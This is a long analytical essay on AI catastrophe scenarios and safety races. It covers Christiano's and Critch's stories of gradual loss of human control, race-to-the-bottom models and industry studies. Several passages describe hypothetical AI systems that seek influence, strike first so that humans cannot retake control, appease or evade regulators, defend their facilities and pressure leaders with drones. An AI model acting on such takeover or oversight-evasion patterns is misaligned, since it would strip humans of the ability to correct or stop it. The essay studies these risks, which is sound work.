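### Is unity only a stopgap?

Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's wording could mislead readers. A news article about the post had described human irrelevance and social breakdown, but not AI systems taking control of military force. Shulman thought the stories ended with AI systems so powerful that even a united humanity could not fight back.

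Christiano largely agreed about the ending but expected failure to come earlier, before AI systems could defeat a united humanity. He worried that talk of a war between AI and a united humanity would make unity and stability sound like a solution when they were only "a stopgap". So he thought division would bring failure sooner, but he doubted that unity would be enough once people had come to depend on systems they could not trust.

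People can also unite earlier, by agreeing not to put such systems in charge of armies or essential services. People would then have far less to fight. The agreement would still be a stopgap, because somebody might eventually want to go ahead, but it would only need to last until researchers solved intent alignment. Christiano's remark is a good reason not to rely on a last-minute alliance, but it is much less relevant to an agreement made before the handover.

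The AI systems might have coordination problems too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked why the most influential systems would allow a catastrophe when they had the most to lose, and suggested that they might police one another instead. Wei Dai answered that the systems might expect humans to coordinate eventually and take back control, and so have a reason to act first. If so, slow and public preparations for a treaty could be dangerous once powerful influence-seeking systems were in use.

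Ngo thought the systems would find it hard to coordinate if each had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai doubted they would need much coordination at all. In China's Warlord Era, many military commanders took power at around the same time without a strong pact. AI systems might likewise break away separately when an opportunity came, whereas humans who want to hold back together need some assurance about what the others will do.

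### Could people recover later?

Part I does not fully explain why a society could not correct this mistake decades later. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could make it permanent and found historical cases of similar ones.

| Mechanism | How it hinders correction | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Whoever gives up a useful technology loses ground to those who keep it | Farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers |
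| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the technology lobby against limits | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | Measured results look good, so critics have little clear evidence | Disagreement about climate change delayed a response |
| Dependency and deskilling | People lose the skills they would need to manage without it | Farming populations became too large to go back to foraging |
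| Opposition to taking back influence | Those who have gained control resist giving it up | British settlers used manipulation, confiscation and war against Māori |

The collective action mechanism explains why organizations would keep using bad proxies after noticing the problem, which Christiano's account of Part I mostly does not. A police chief who stopped using a biased prediction system might see reported crime rise and lose the job. The ambiguity mechanism makes the collective action problem harder to solve, because people who disagree about whether a problem exists are unlikely to agree to limit themselves.

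New Zealand is Clarke's closest analogy. Māori were the only people there in 1769, but by 1872 the British had gained considerable control. British traders offered guns and metal tools in return for land. Tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had a strong reason to trade. Together, these sales helped the British settle and gain power. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. A tribe that refused to trade would have been in much the same position as Christiano's braking state.

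The analogy also shows how the two stories overlap. The settlers had their own goals and turned to force when cooperation no longer served those goals. This makes them more like the influence-seeking systems of Part II than like tools that faithfully improve a bad statistic.

The cases may also make permanence look more likely than it is, because in all of them people failed to correct the problem in time. Clarke suggested looking for cases where the mechanisms did not have this effect. The Montreal Protocol is an obvious candidate, since governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals even though manufacturers had a commercial reason to keep selling them.

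Commenting on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect a permanent failure, and that the other three mechanisms mattered less. Shah thought competition would matter mostly because it makes people become dependent sooner.

### The objection about power-seeking

Another critic went further and argued that none of the five mechanisms could make misaligned AI permanent unless the AI sought power. Collective action problems and ambiguity might delay a response, but the critic saw no reason for them to be much worse in a few hundred years than now. Regulatory capture would be the fault of the people who control AI, and better intent alignment would not fix it. Dependency makes AI hard to give up, but people could still repair it. The critic pointed out that YouTube began by recommending videos that got the most clicks and later changed its system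 to learn from human feedback. The remaining mechanism, opposition, in which AI systems try to stop people from changing them, is already a form of power-seeking.

The objection is strong against the idea that bad proxies alone would trap people forever, but weaker against the five mechanisms in combination, as Clarke presented them. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity only have to delay people until the AI systems can resist. In Christiano's story, too, the systems oppose large reforms only after a period in which people can still fix things. A temporary failure to agree could then have permanent results, but only if the technical problem also remained unsolved.

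How much resistance to expect depends on what the systems can do. Clarke was more hopeful about a world of many AI services, each with a narrow task. A police system that only had to minimize complaints by the end of the day might better protect people who didn't complain, but it would have no reason to spend years changing public opinion. A more general system might divide its opponents or cut funding for research on better AI.

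Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replied that companies and armies have strong incentives to build general systems because long-term planning is so valuable to them. She called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor gains in the short term but together they destroy everything people value. She did not say why actors who all faced that destruction could not agree to limit general systems.

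## Models and industry studies of safety races, up to 2020

Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Christiano worried that an actor who slows down will lose ground to one who does not. By 2020 a few researchers had examined that idea more closely. Some had built a mathematical model of a race to develop AI, and others had asked what would make AI companies cooperate. Will Hunt had studied how the aviation industry, which is both competitive and unusually safe, was adopting AI.

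### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The larger *µ* is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety.

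The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

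*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If one team switches to complete safety while the other stays at one half, the careful team wins one race in eight. Its expected payoff falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44 percent. In this case the pessimists are right that a cautious team usually loses and does little to prevent disaster.

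If both teams choose complete safety, there is no disaster and each gets 0.5, twice what it gets from racing. A promise alone would not be enough, because a team that was sure its rival would be completely safe would do best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, for a payoff of 0.544. That gain is less than 0.05, so a certain penalty of a twentieth of the value of winning would remove the incentive to cheat.

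### More teams and more information

The table shows the chance of disaster if *µ* is 2 instead of 1, with enmity still at 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous here, but there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a *µ* of 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

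Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can only be as safe as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team would cut its safety precautions and overtake it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 therefore runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

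Lower enmity reduces the risk. In the two-team case, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33 to 19 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent when capabilities are public.

In both cases the most capable team always wins. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is also at least as careful as any other team, because stronger teams have more room to take precautions. The model predicts that fear of being overtaken will make every team less careful than it would like, but not that reckless teams will overtake careful ones.

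### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is a binding agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams which trust each other more could consider agreements to move away from the equilibrium, but the paper gives the idea only one sentence and does not model it. In the model, each team chooses its safety level separately and only once. Teams can't watch what a rival does and respond, and no court or regulator can penalize them.

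Secrecy may also be less helpful in practice than in the model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve. To verify an agreement, rivals may need to reveal some of the information that makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous.

In the model, the race also ends when one team wins. Christiano instead described a world in which many organizations gradually hand over decisions to AI and none wins outright. A company that keeps human review in that world may be at a disadvantage every year, but it can also change course if its competitors do. The model does not estimate how large that disadvantage would be.

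### When companies might cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, considered a broader set of incentives. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, regulators may not understand it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

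Askell and colleagues also doubted their own assumption that being first brings a real advantage, which a race to the bottom requires. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research suggests that arriving late is often better. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" and not as a prediction. They also treated companies as caring only about profit, which they did not believe, to study something close to the worst case.

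Their paper lists five things that make a company more likely to cooperate, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable investment in safety while still competing in other ways:

- It has more confidence that others will cooperate (high trust).
- It gains more when everyone cooperates (shared upside).
- It loses less if it cooperates and others do not (low exposure).
- It gains less by cheating on those who cooperate (low advantage).
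- It loses more if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

These factors overlap with Dafoe's conditions for cooperation between states, but they are easier to connect to the two-firm game. Trust corresponds to the probability *q*, and the other four factors correspond to a firm's four payoffs. When trust alone isn't enough, somebody has to change the payoffs. A promise to help a careful rival, for example, reduces what that rival could lose by cooperating. OpenAI made such a promise in 2018, when it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building very general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

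Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies. The first is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Companies could also work together on safety research, within the limits of antitrust law, and open more of their development to outside scrutiny. Finally, governments and others could penalize low standards and reward high ones, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware.

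Experience in two older industries suggests that the last strategy matters a great deal. US nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry has a voluntary program called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear program more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. If so, companies can do much of their own regulation but may still need an outside enforcer.

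The paper shows how cooperation could become rational, but it has no evidence on whether AI companies would take these steps.

### Aviation and the race to the top

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Hunt looked for a race to the bottom in aviation, where one might expect it because airlines compete hard, have thin profit margins and could save money through automation. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt interviewed people who worked in aviation and examined how the industry was using automation. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety. The preliminary findings pointed to a gentle race to the top, in which competitors push safety standards up.

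Aviation companies were using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support human decisions, but they were not giving it full control of aircraft. They had reasons to wait. Certification takes a long time, regulators had not settled how to show that an AI system was safe, and there were no standards yet for such systems. This case is closer to the question of delegation than the 2013 model is, because it concerns which decisions competing companies leave to people.

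A crash can also hurt the whole industry by making travelers afraid to fly, so companies discourage one another from competing over who is safer. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Boeing paid large fines and lost future contracts after the 737 MAX crashes, but those crashes also show that strong incentives do not prevent every failure.

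The study is good evidence against the claim that competition always drives companies to delegate as much as they can. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because aviation already had demanding regulators and a plane crash is sudden and easy to recognize. In Christiano's first story, the harm builds up slowly while the measured results look good. People who work in aviation may also have been inclined to describe their industry's safety culture favorably.

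Hunt's preliminary finding that military aviation was even more conservative about automation than commercial aviation is perhaps more surprising. It suggests that military competition had not produced a rush to automate aircraft by 2020. It does not refute Robert Work's expectation that the United States would give machines more authority if its adversaries gained an advantage by doing so, because nobody was yet fighting a war against a highly automated air force.

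### What later models changed

Economists returned to these questions in 2026, and most of their results support the earlier warning about having more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes toward speed and the danger rises. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company may as well try to win, because it will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway.

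*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much companies might gain from a common rule. In its model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower gives safety research time to catch up. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, chosen only to maximize their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

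Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs would race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence of whether labs really are racing this hard. If they are, the model suggests that they have a great deal to gain from an agreement. The risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. These figures depend on the assumption that adding a lab does not itself add danger if all labs go at the same pace.

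The 2026 models disagree more about whether a single company can do any good by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with everything else the labs have at stake, and may speed up if it is small. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a shared rule, but this is still less bleak than the usual assumption that a cautious company just loses its place to a reckless one.

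### Which kinds of information help

The later work also qualifies the 2013 finding that information is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states competing to use a dangerous military technology and finds that revealing their capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but may compete harder when they discover that they are close.

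Seeing what a rival does is different from knowing how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled two companies that can each permanently stop developing a technology. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk. A company at that level is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs.

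When each company thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, both race to disaster. With more trust, they may stop at once or race, depending on what each expects. Restraint is usually easier when companies can observe it in each other, though faster monitoring can tempt a company to wait for its rival to stop first.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan notes that publication would work less well in practice, because labs would delay or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

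### Restraint without a binding agreement

Companies might even hold back without an enforceable deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*. There is no danger until the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own technology advances and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. The result depends on *λ*, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both raced:

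- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep to a safe pace.
- If *λ* is higher still, keeping to a safe pace is stable and racing at all costs is not.

In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With *λ* at 0.9, two companies that start level each get a payoff of 0.40 if they keep to a safe pace and about 0.345 if they race. But if a company has a small lead over a rival that is determined to race, it gets 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing from the start. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by less than 2 percent, while two level companies gain about 16 percent by slowing down together.

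This result requires companies to recognize the danger and treat it as a loss to themselves. Being able to see each other's progress also helps. In the middle range, companies that can hide new systems for long enough have too much to gain by cheating, so the safe pace does not last.

Other models describe rivals who hold back for selfish reasons. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, but also that companies may delay to learn from a rival's experiments. The second finding fits the doubt Askell and colleagues had raised about first-mover advantages.

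There is much less evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyzes the choices of 338 people who played the race game mentioned earlier. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk, and the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

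The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In analyses the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Winners usually played less safely than losers, though the rules gave unsafe players a head start. The experiment supports the idea that fear of falling behind drives people to take risks, but it did not test whether they would have kept an agreement.

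### What the storytellers could assume

The work available by 2020 gave Christiano and Critch good reason to think that competition could make everyone less careful than they wanted to be. If being first is very valuable, teams can move faster by cutting safety, and rivals make their choices separately, then a team that is careful when its rivals are not will often lose. In 2021, Critch cited both the race model and Hunt's study.

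This work did not support the further assumption that rivals could not agree. Armstrong and colleagues left agreements out of their model, and Askell and colleagues wrote mostly about how to reach them. Hunt described an industry that competed fiercely under shared safety rules.

The case for pessimism about states had even less support. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies, Hunt had only preliminary findings about the military, and the teams in the 2013 model could be companies or countries. None of these works included an estimate of how quickly a country that kept people in charge of its economy or army would fall behind one that did not.

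## March 2021: Critch's stories of many competing AI systems

On March 31, 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories about what might happen after companies and countries hand over most of their decisions to AI. Humanity dies out in each story, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. The 2013 race model, by contrast, ends when one team wins, and Hunt's aviation study covered an industry where people were still in charge.

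A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people take the lead or someone wanders off and has to catch up.

Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. He suspects the same may be true of AI. Fixing or shutting down one company's systems would not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face. The two-firm game is similar, since a firm that keeps review alone is much worse off, but both gain if they both keep it. So the existence of a RAAP is, if anything, a reason to negotiate with all the rivals at once, rather than a reason to think they can't agree.

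### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, several technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and it eventually replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry. The most automated companies can make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. A group of them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and manufacturing becomes able to supply all its own needs. Critch calls this group the production web.

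One company extends the software to engineering, so that it can upgrade itself. Within a few years most companies in the web have retired all their human workers with generous packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators can't work out how the companies make them, partly because the companies have switched to digital currencies and no longer leave a paper trail in human ones. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong goals, no one can stop them, because people depend on them too much and their facilities are too well defended. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

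Critch credits the idea of an economy that runs without people to the blogger Scott Alexander, who called it an "ascended economy" in 2016. Critch added versions of the story in which different agents take the steps. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because, in Critch's view, competitive pressure works like a control loop. Whatever the order of events, it favors faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including humans.

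These variants illustrate robustness but don't test it, because Critch wrote them all with the same ending. He changes which job is automated first but never lets rivals make a deal, which would be a bigger change. Still, the variants suggest what a deal would have to cover. A treaty on management software would do nothing in the version where engineers are automated first. Negotiators would need a broader limit, such as requiring a person to approve every large contract, and broader limits are harder to define and check.

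### Companies and countries that fall behind

In every version, companies that automate less than their competitors lose ground. A national government could relieve this pressure to automate by setting the same rule for all of them, and governments try this in the version with automated banks (1c). They require the companies and their banks to report regularly on what they spend, how this serves their business goals, and how those goals will benefit society. But some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules loosen them or "fall behind in significance".

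Christiano's braking states had the same difficulty, except that here the countries are mainly competing for business. Critch does not say why the strict countries couldn't adopt a common rule. Such a rule might give them considerable power, because the booming countries earn much of their money from exports. If the strict countries are among the customers, they could refuse goods from any company that doesn't file reports, much as the Montreal Protocol banned imports from countries outside the treaty.

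A company that makes 40 percent of its profit in the strict countries would rather file reports than lose those customers, as long as reporting costs less than that 40 percent. The story is therefore most plausible if the strict countries are small markets or if reporting is extremely expensive. It might be, because a company that has to explain its decisions to people could lose much of the speed that made it successful. Voters in the strict countries would also have to give up some very cheap goods.

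### Too pleased to object

Critch's fastest version of the Production Web (1d) takes only a couple of years. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which here are businesses run by AI. There are five on day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company.

People like the results. One DAO pays for free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. Many existing homeowners, whose property is losing value, get free cars and yachts so that they won't ask for regulation. Other DAOs run news sites that publish favorable stories, and some religious leaders call the whole thing a miracle. A few officials are worried, but "unlike a pandemic, the DAOs appear to be beneficial", so governments respond more slowly and with less coordination.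 Before governments can act together, the DAOs have started building well-defended facilities of their own.

In the second year, some DAOs build factories that each produce five more factories a day. If materials never ran out, one factory would become nearly 280,000 in a week. By comparison, governments took more than a decade to get from the first warnings about ozone damage to a treaty.

Speed and public satisfaction are separate obstacles that call for different remedies. A satisfied public doesn't ask for an agreement, so better information about the danger might help. But if events move fast enough, even governments that fully understood the danger would have no time to negotiate, and only an agreement made in advance would help. Critch took no position on how fast the story could happen in reality, so he doesn't argue that events would outrun governments as they do in the plot.

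### Too late to stop

In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web and go back to an economy run by humans. The governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

Reluctance to start such a war is understandable, but it can't be the whole explanation if the alternative is extinction. Counting only lives, governments would be right to fight a war that killed one person in ten if they were sure to win and the chance that the companies would otherwise kill everyone was above 10 percent. The order of events explains the rest, because people first ask for a shutdown when it is still unclear whether the companies are dangerous, and by the time they are certain, they can no longer win.

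Dependence explains why the failure is permanent, but not why governments let it get that far. They could have required companies to keep enough human staff to run essential services, or kept some farms and power stations outside the web, while both were still cheap. A country that did this alone would have grown more slowly, so the explanation is again that countries compete and nobody proposes a common rule.

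### The Flash War

Critch's war story has a different obstacle. Two countries each develop AI to monitor foreign weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to retaliate with all-out destruction if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people monitor the systems but are under public orders to retaliate if they perceive an attack, so a false alarm has the same result. Human review gives little protection when the reviewers have only the machine's report and are not allowed to wait.

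Critch accepts that one could call this an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he thinks answering major threats with major threats is an essential part of the cause. He suggests Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call it a structural risk, arising from deep distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate.

Countries that distrust each other can still reduce this risk. Suppose two countries each have a system with a 0.1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war. Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 9.5 percent. If the two governments agreed to check every alarm with each other before firing, and this exposed nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would fall to about 1 percent. But each government would have to accept a delay that a real attacker could exploit.

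In this story, the two countries can also monitor each other's weapons safely from outside, which states in arms control have usually been unable to do. Coe and Vaynman argued that this inability is largely why agreements are rare. The two countries use their monitoring only to decide when to fire. They could also use it to verify limits on the weapons, where a false reading would be more likely to lead to a complaint than to a war.

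Critch thinks a slow war would leave more time for peacemakers. It could still end in extinction, for example if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

### The negotiations that never happen

The major powers make no serious attempt to agree on limits to automation in any of these stories. The governments in version 1c set their rules separately, and those in 1d are slow to act. Critch describes no summit or draft treaty, and no country that signs an agreement and then cheats.

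Version 1d contains two agreements, both arranged by AI systems. One DAO brokers a deal in which every nuclear-armed country gives up its nuclear weapons, after armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them. Later, the three DAOs covering the Earth with factories avoid a conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Critch imagines that rival AI systems could settle a contest over the whole world, while human governments never manage to discuss one over business software. That might happen if AI systems are much better negotiators than people. But then governments might use the same systems to negotiate with each other, a possibility raised in the April 2021 debate over the post.

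Critch's post describes the problems in his stories as tractable, though he adds that he doesn't expect to convince readers of this there. He wanted people to recognize the problems first, since bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. In the stories people fail to solve the problems, but Critch did not present this as proof that rivals can't agree. He doesn't argue at length that people could succeed or that they would fail.

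Critch sketches a two-part remedy. The first part is to make sure all the agents involved, human and artificial, strongly prefer that people not lose their place in the world. The second is to reduce competitive pressure to "a more tolerable level" and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways for the agents to deal with one another. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but says more work is needed to define a tolerable level and to find out what would convince the companies involved.

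In the two-firm game, the pressure is tolerable once a firm gains nothing by being the only one to drop review. The firms can still compete in every other way, so this is a much smaller change than ending competition. However, governments would have to find out how much a real firm would gain from dropping review when others don't.

Critch also points out that some RAAPs are good. He endorses a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to find the best ways of regulating AI, and he admires organizations whose routines keep dangerous work reliable. A treaty could have the same robustness that makes harmful processes hard to stop, if it kept working when a government changed or one member left.

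### How long a slower company could last

In January 2023, *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reprinted Adam Shimi's review of Critch's post. Shimi called the post one of the most important ever written on AI catastrophe and had asked everyone he mentored in alignment research to study it, because it shows that disaster doesn't require one AI system to take over the world. But he found some of its assumptions unconvincing.

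When another reader asked which assumptions he meant, Shimi named the assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In the stories, companies automate a job as soon as software does it better, and automated banks take over when human-run ones are too slow. Shimi objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a company that automates. He expected that Critch could deal with most of these factors by working out the scenarios further.

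The objection affects the timing of the handover more than its direction. Suppose automated competitors push prices down to their own costs, and a company that keeps human managers has higher costs and so loses 5 percent of its revenue each year. Savings worth half a year's revenue would cover that loss for ten years. If the loss were 50 percent, the same savings would last one year. Companies with slack could therefore give governments several years to negotiate while AI is only slightly cheaper than people, but not much time once it is far cheaper.

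Customers may also restrain companies less than Shimi suggests. The public in Critch's stories is delighted with the products, and companies in the production web sell largely to one another. Regulation is probably more dependable, as Hunt's study of aviation suggests.

### Market structure

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch develop the RAAP concept, explained it in more economic terms in the comments. He argued that to understand a multipolar failure, one should look at the market as a whole and not at what particular firms do. That means asking whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He thought such a failure would most likely come about through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

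This makes the problem look more manageable, because governments already have laws and agencies that deal with market structure. Critch says nobody can bring a successful case against the companies because antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge a company's conduct by whether it harms consumers, for example by raising prices. Companies that give people cheap goods pass that test. But legislators can change a legal standard, and Critch doesn't explain why they wouldn't.

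Antitrust could also make matters worse. Breaking up a dominant company would create more competitors, and in most of the race models, more competitors means more danger. Antitrust law can also stop companies from agreeing to slow down together. Gilbert's approach is most promising if new rules would restrain harmful conduct rather than simply add rivals, and would allow companies to cooperate on safety.

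### The 2023 version

Two years later, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the Production Web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper that classifies the large-scale risks of AI by who is responsible for them. They placed the story under "diffusion of responsibility", alongside a real example, the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterward and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible.

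The new version makes the failure to agree explicit. Critch and Russell list it as one of the story's four main steps, in which people could not decide together when, or how much, to slow the technology down or shut it off. They say the technology goes from helpful to harmful so gradually that collective action is hard to start. At the end, people must also work out together how to physically stop the companies. In the best case they succeed, and then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

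Gradual harm is a reason to expect delay, but the paper also gives an example of people overcoming it. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health even though nobody notices the lead in a single meal, so the United States tests and regulates food. Critch and Russell want similar regulation for algorithms, and suggest that companies report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money.

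Critch recognizes that national rules may not be enough. Unless more places adopt laws like the European Union's data protection rules, he says, such laws may only determine where harmful algorithms operate. He therefore calls for one or more institutions to monitor how AI systems interact around the world and to check whether humanity can still shut them down. He doesn't say how rival governments would be brought to accept this.

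*TASRA* also describes AI directly weakening governments' ability to coordinate. In this story, governments use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains it to keep users engaged, so it settles short-term disputes while making the agreements between governments ever more complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade relations decline, and wars become more frequent. Unlike the people in the Production Web, who fail to reach an agreement in time, these governments reach many agreements and are worse off for it. AI help with negotiations would therefore be valuable only if governments could tell whether the resulting agreements were good.

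### The 2024 forecast

Critch later became much more specific about the odds. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at about 85 percent. Of that, 35 percentage points came from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly anything people can. The other 50 came from "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually give up control of the economy, as in the Production Web. By these estimates, if humanity got through the first danger, it would still have about a 77 percent chance of dying out from the second.

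Critch based the forecast on his own judgment, not a model, and asked readers to treat it as something they could change. The forecast is consistent with his earlier remark that the problems are tractable, since people may be able to solve a problem and still be unlikely to do it.

Critch again proposed a collective remedy, in which humanity would have to coordinate globally and permanently to protect industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He had started a healthcare company partly for this reason. He thought such businesses would have a commercial interest in lobbying for policies that keep humans alive, and that useful products also help people coordinate. When millions of people try an AI system, each learns what it can do and knows that others have learned it too.

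But his explanation of why coordination might fail had changed. He had mainly blamed competitive pressure in 2021, but in 2024 he emphasized "successionism", his word for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1 to 10 percent of people to go along with this willingly and to gain power as they did. He estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already felt this way. Such conversations are weaker evidence than a survey, because the people who talk to Critch about extinction may not be typical of AI developers.

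If Critch is right, some of the players don't want the outcome that everyone else would prefer, so this is a different problem from the bargaining failure in the two-firm game. Intent alignment wouldn't help, since an obedient AI system would carry out its successionist owner's wishes. The other 90 to 99 percent of people would need to restrain the minority without its consent. Governments routinely do this within their own borders, but here they would have to do it in every country where such a group could build a self-sufficient economy.

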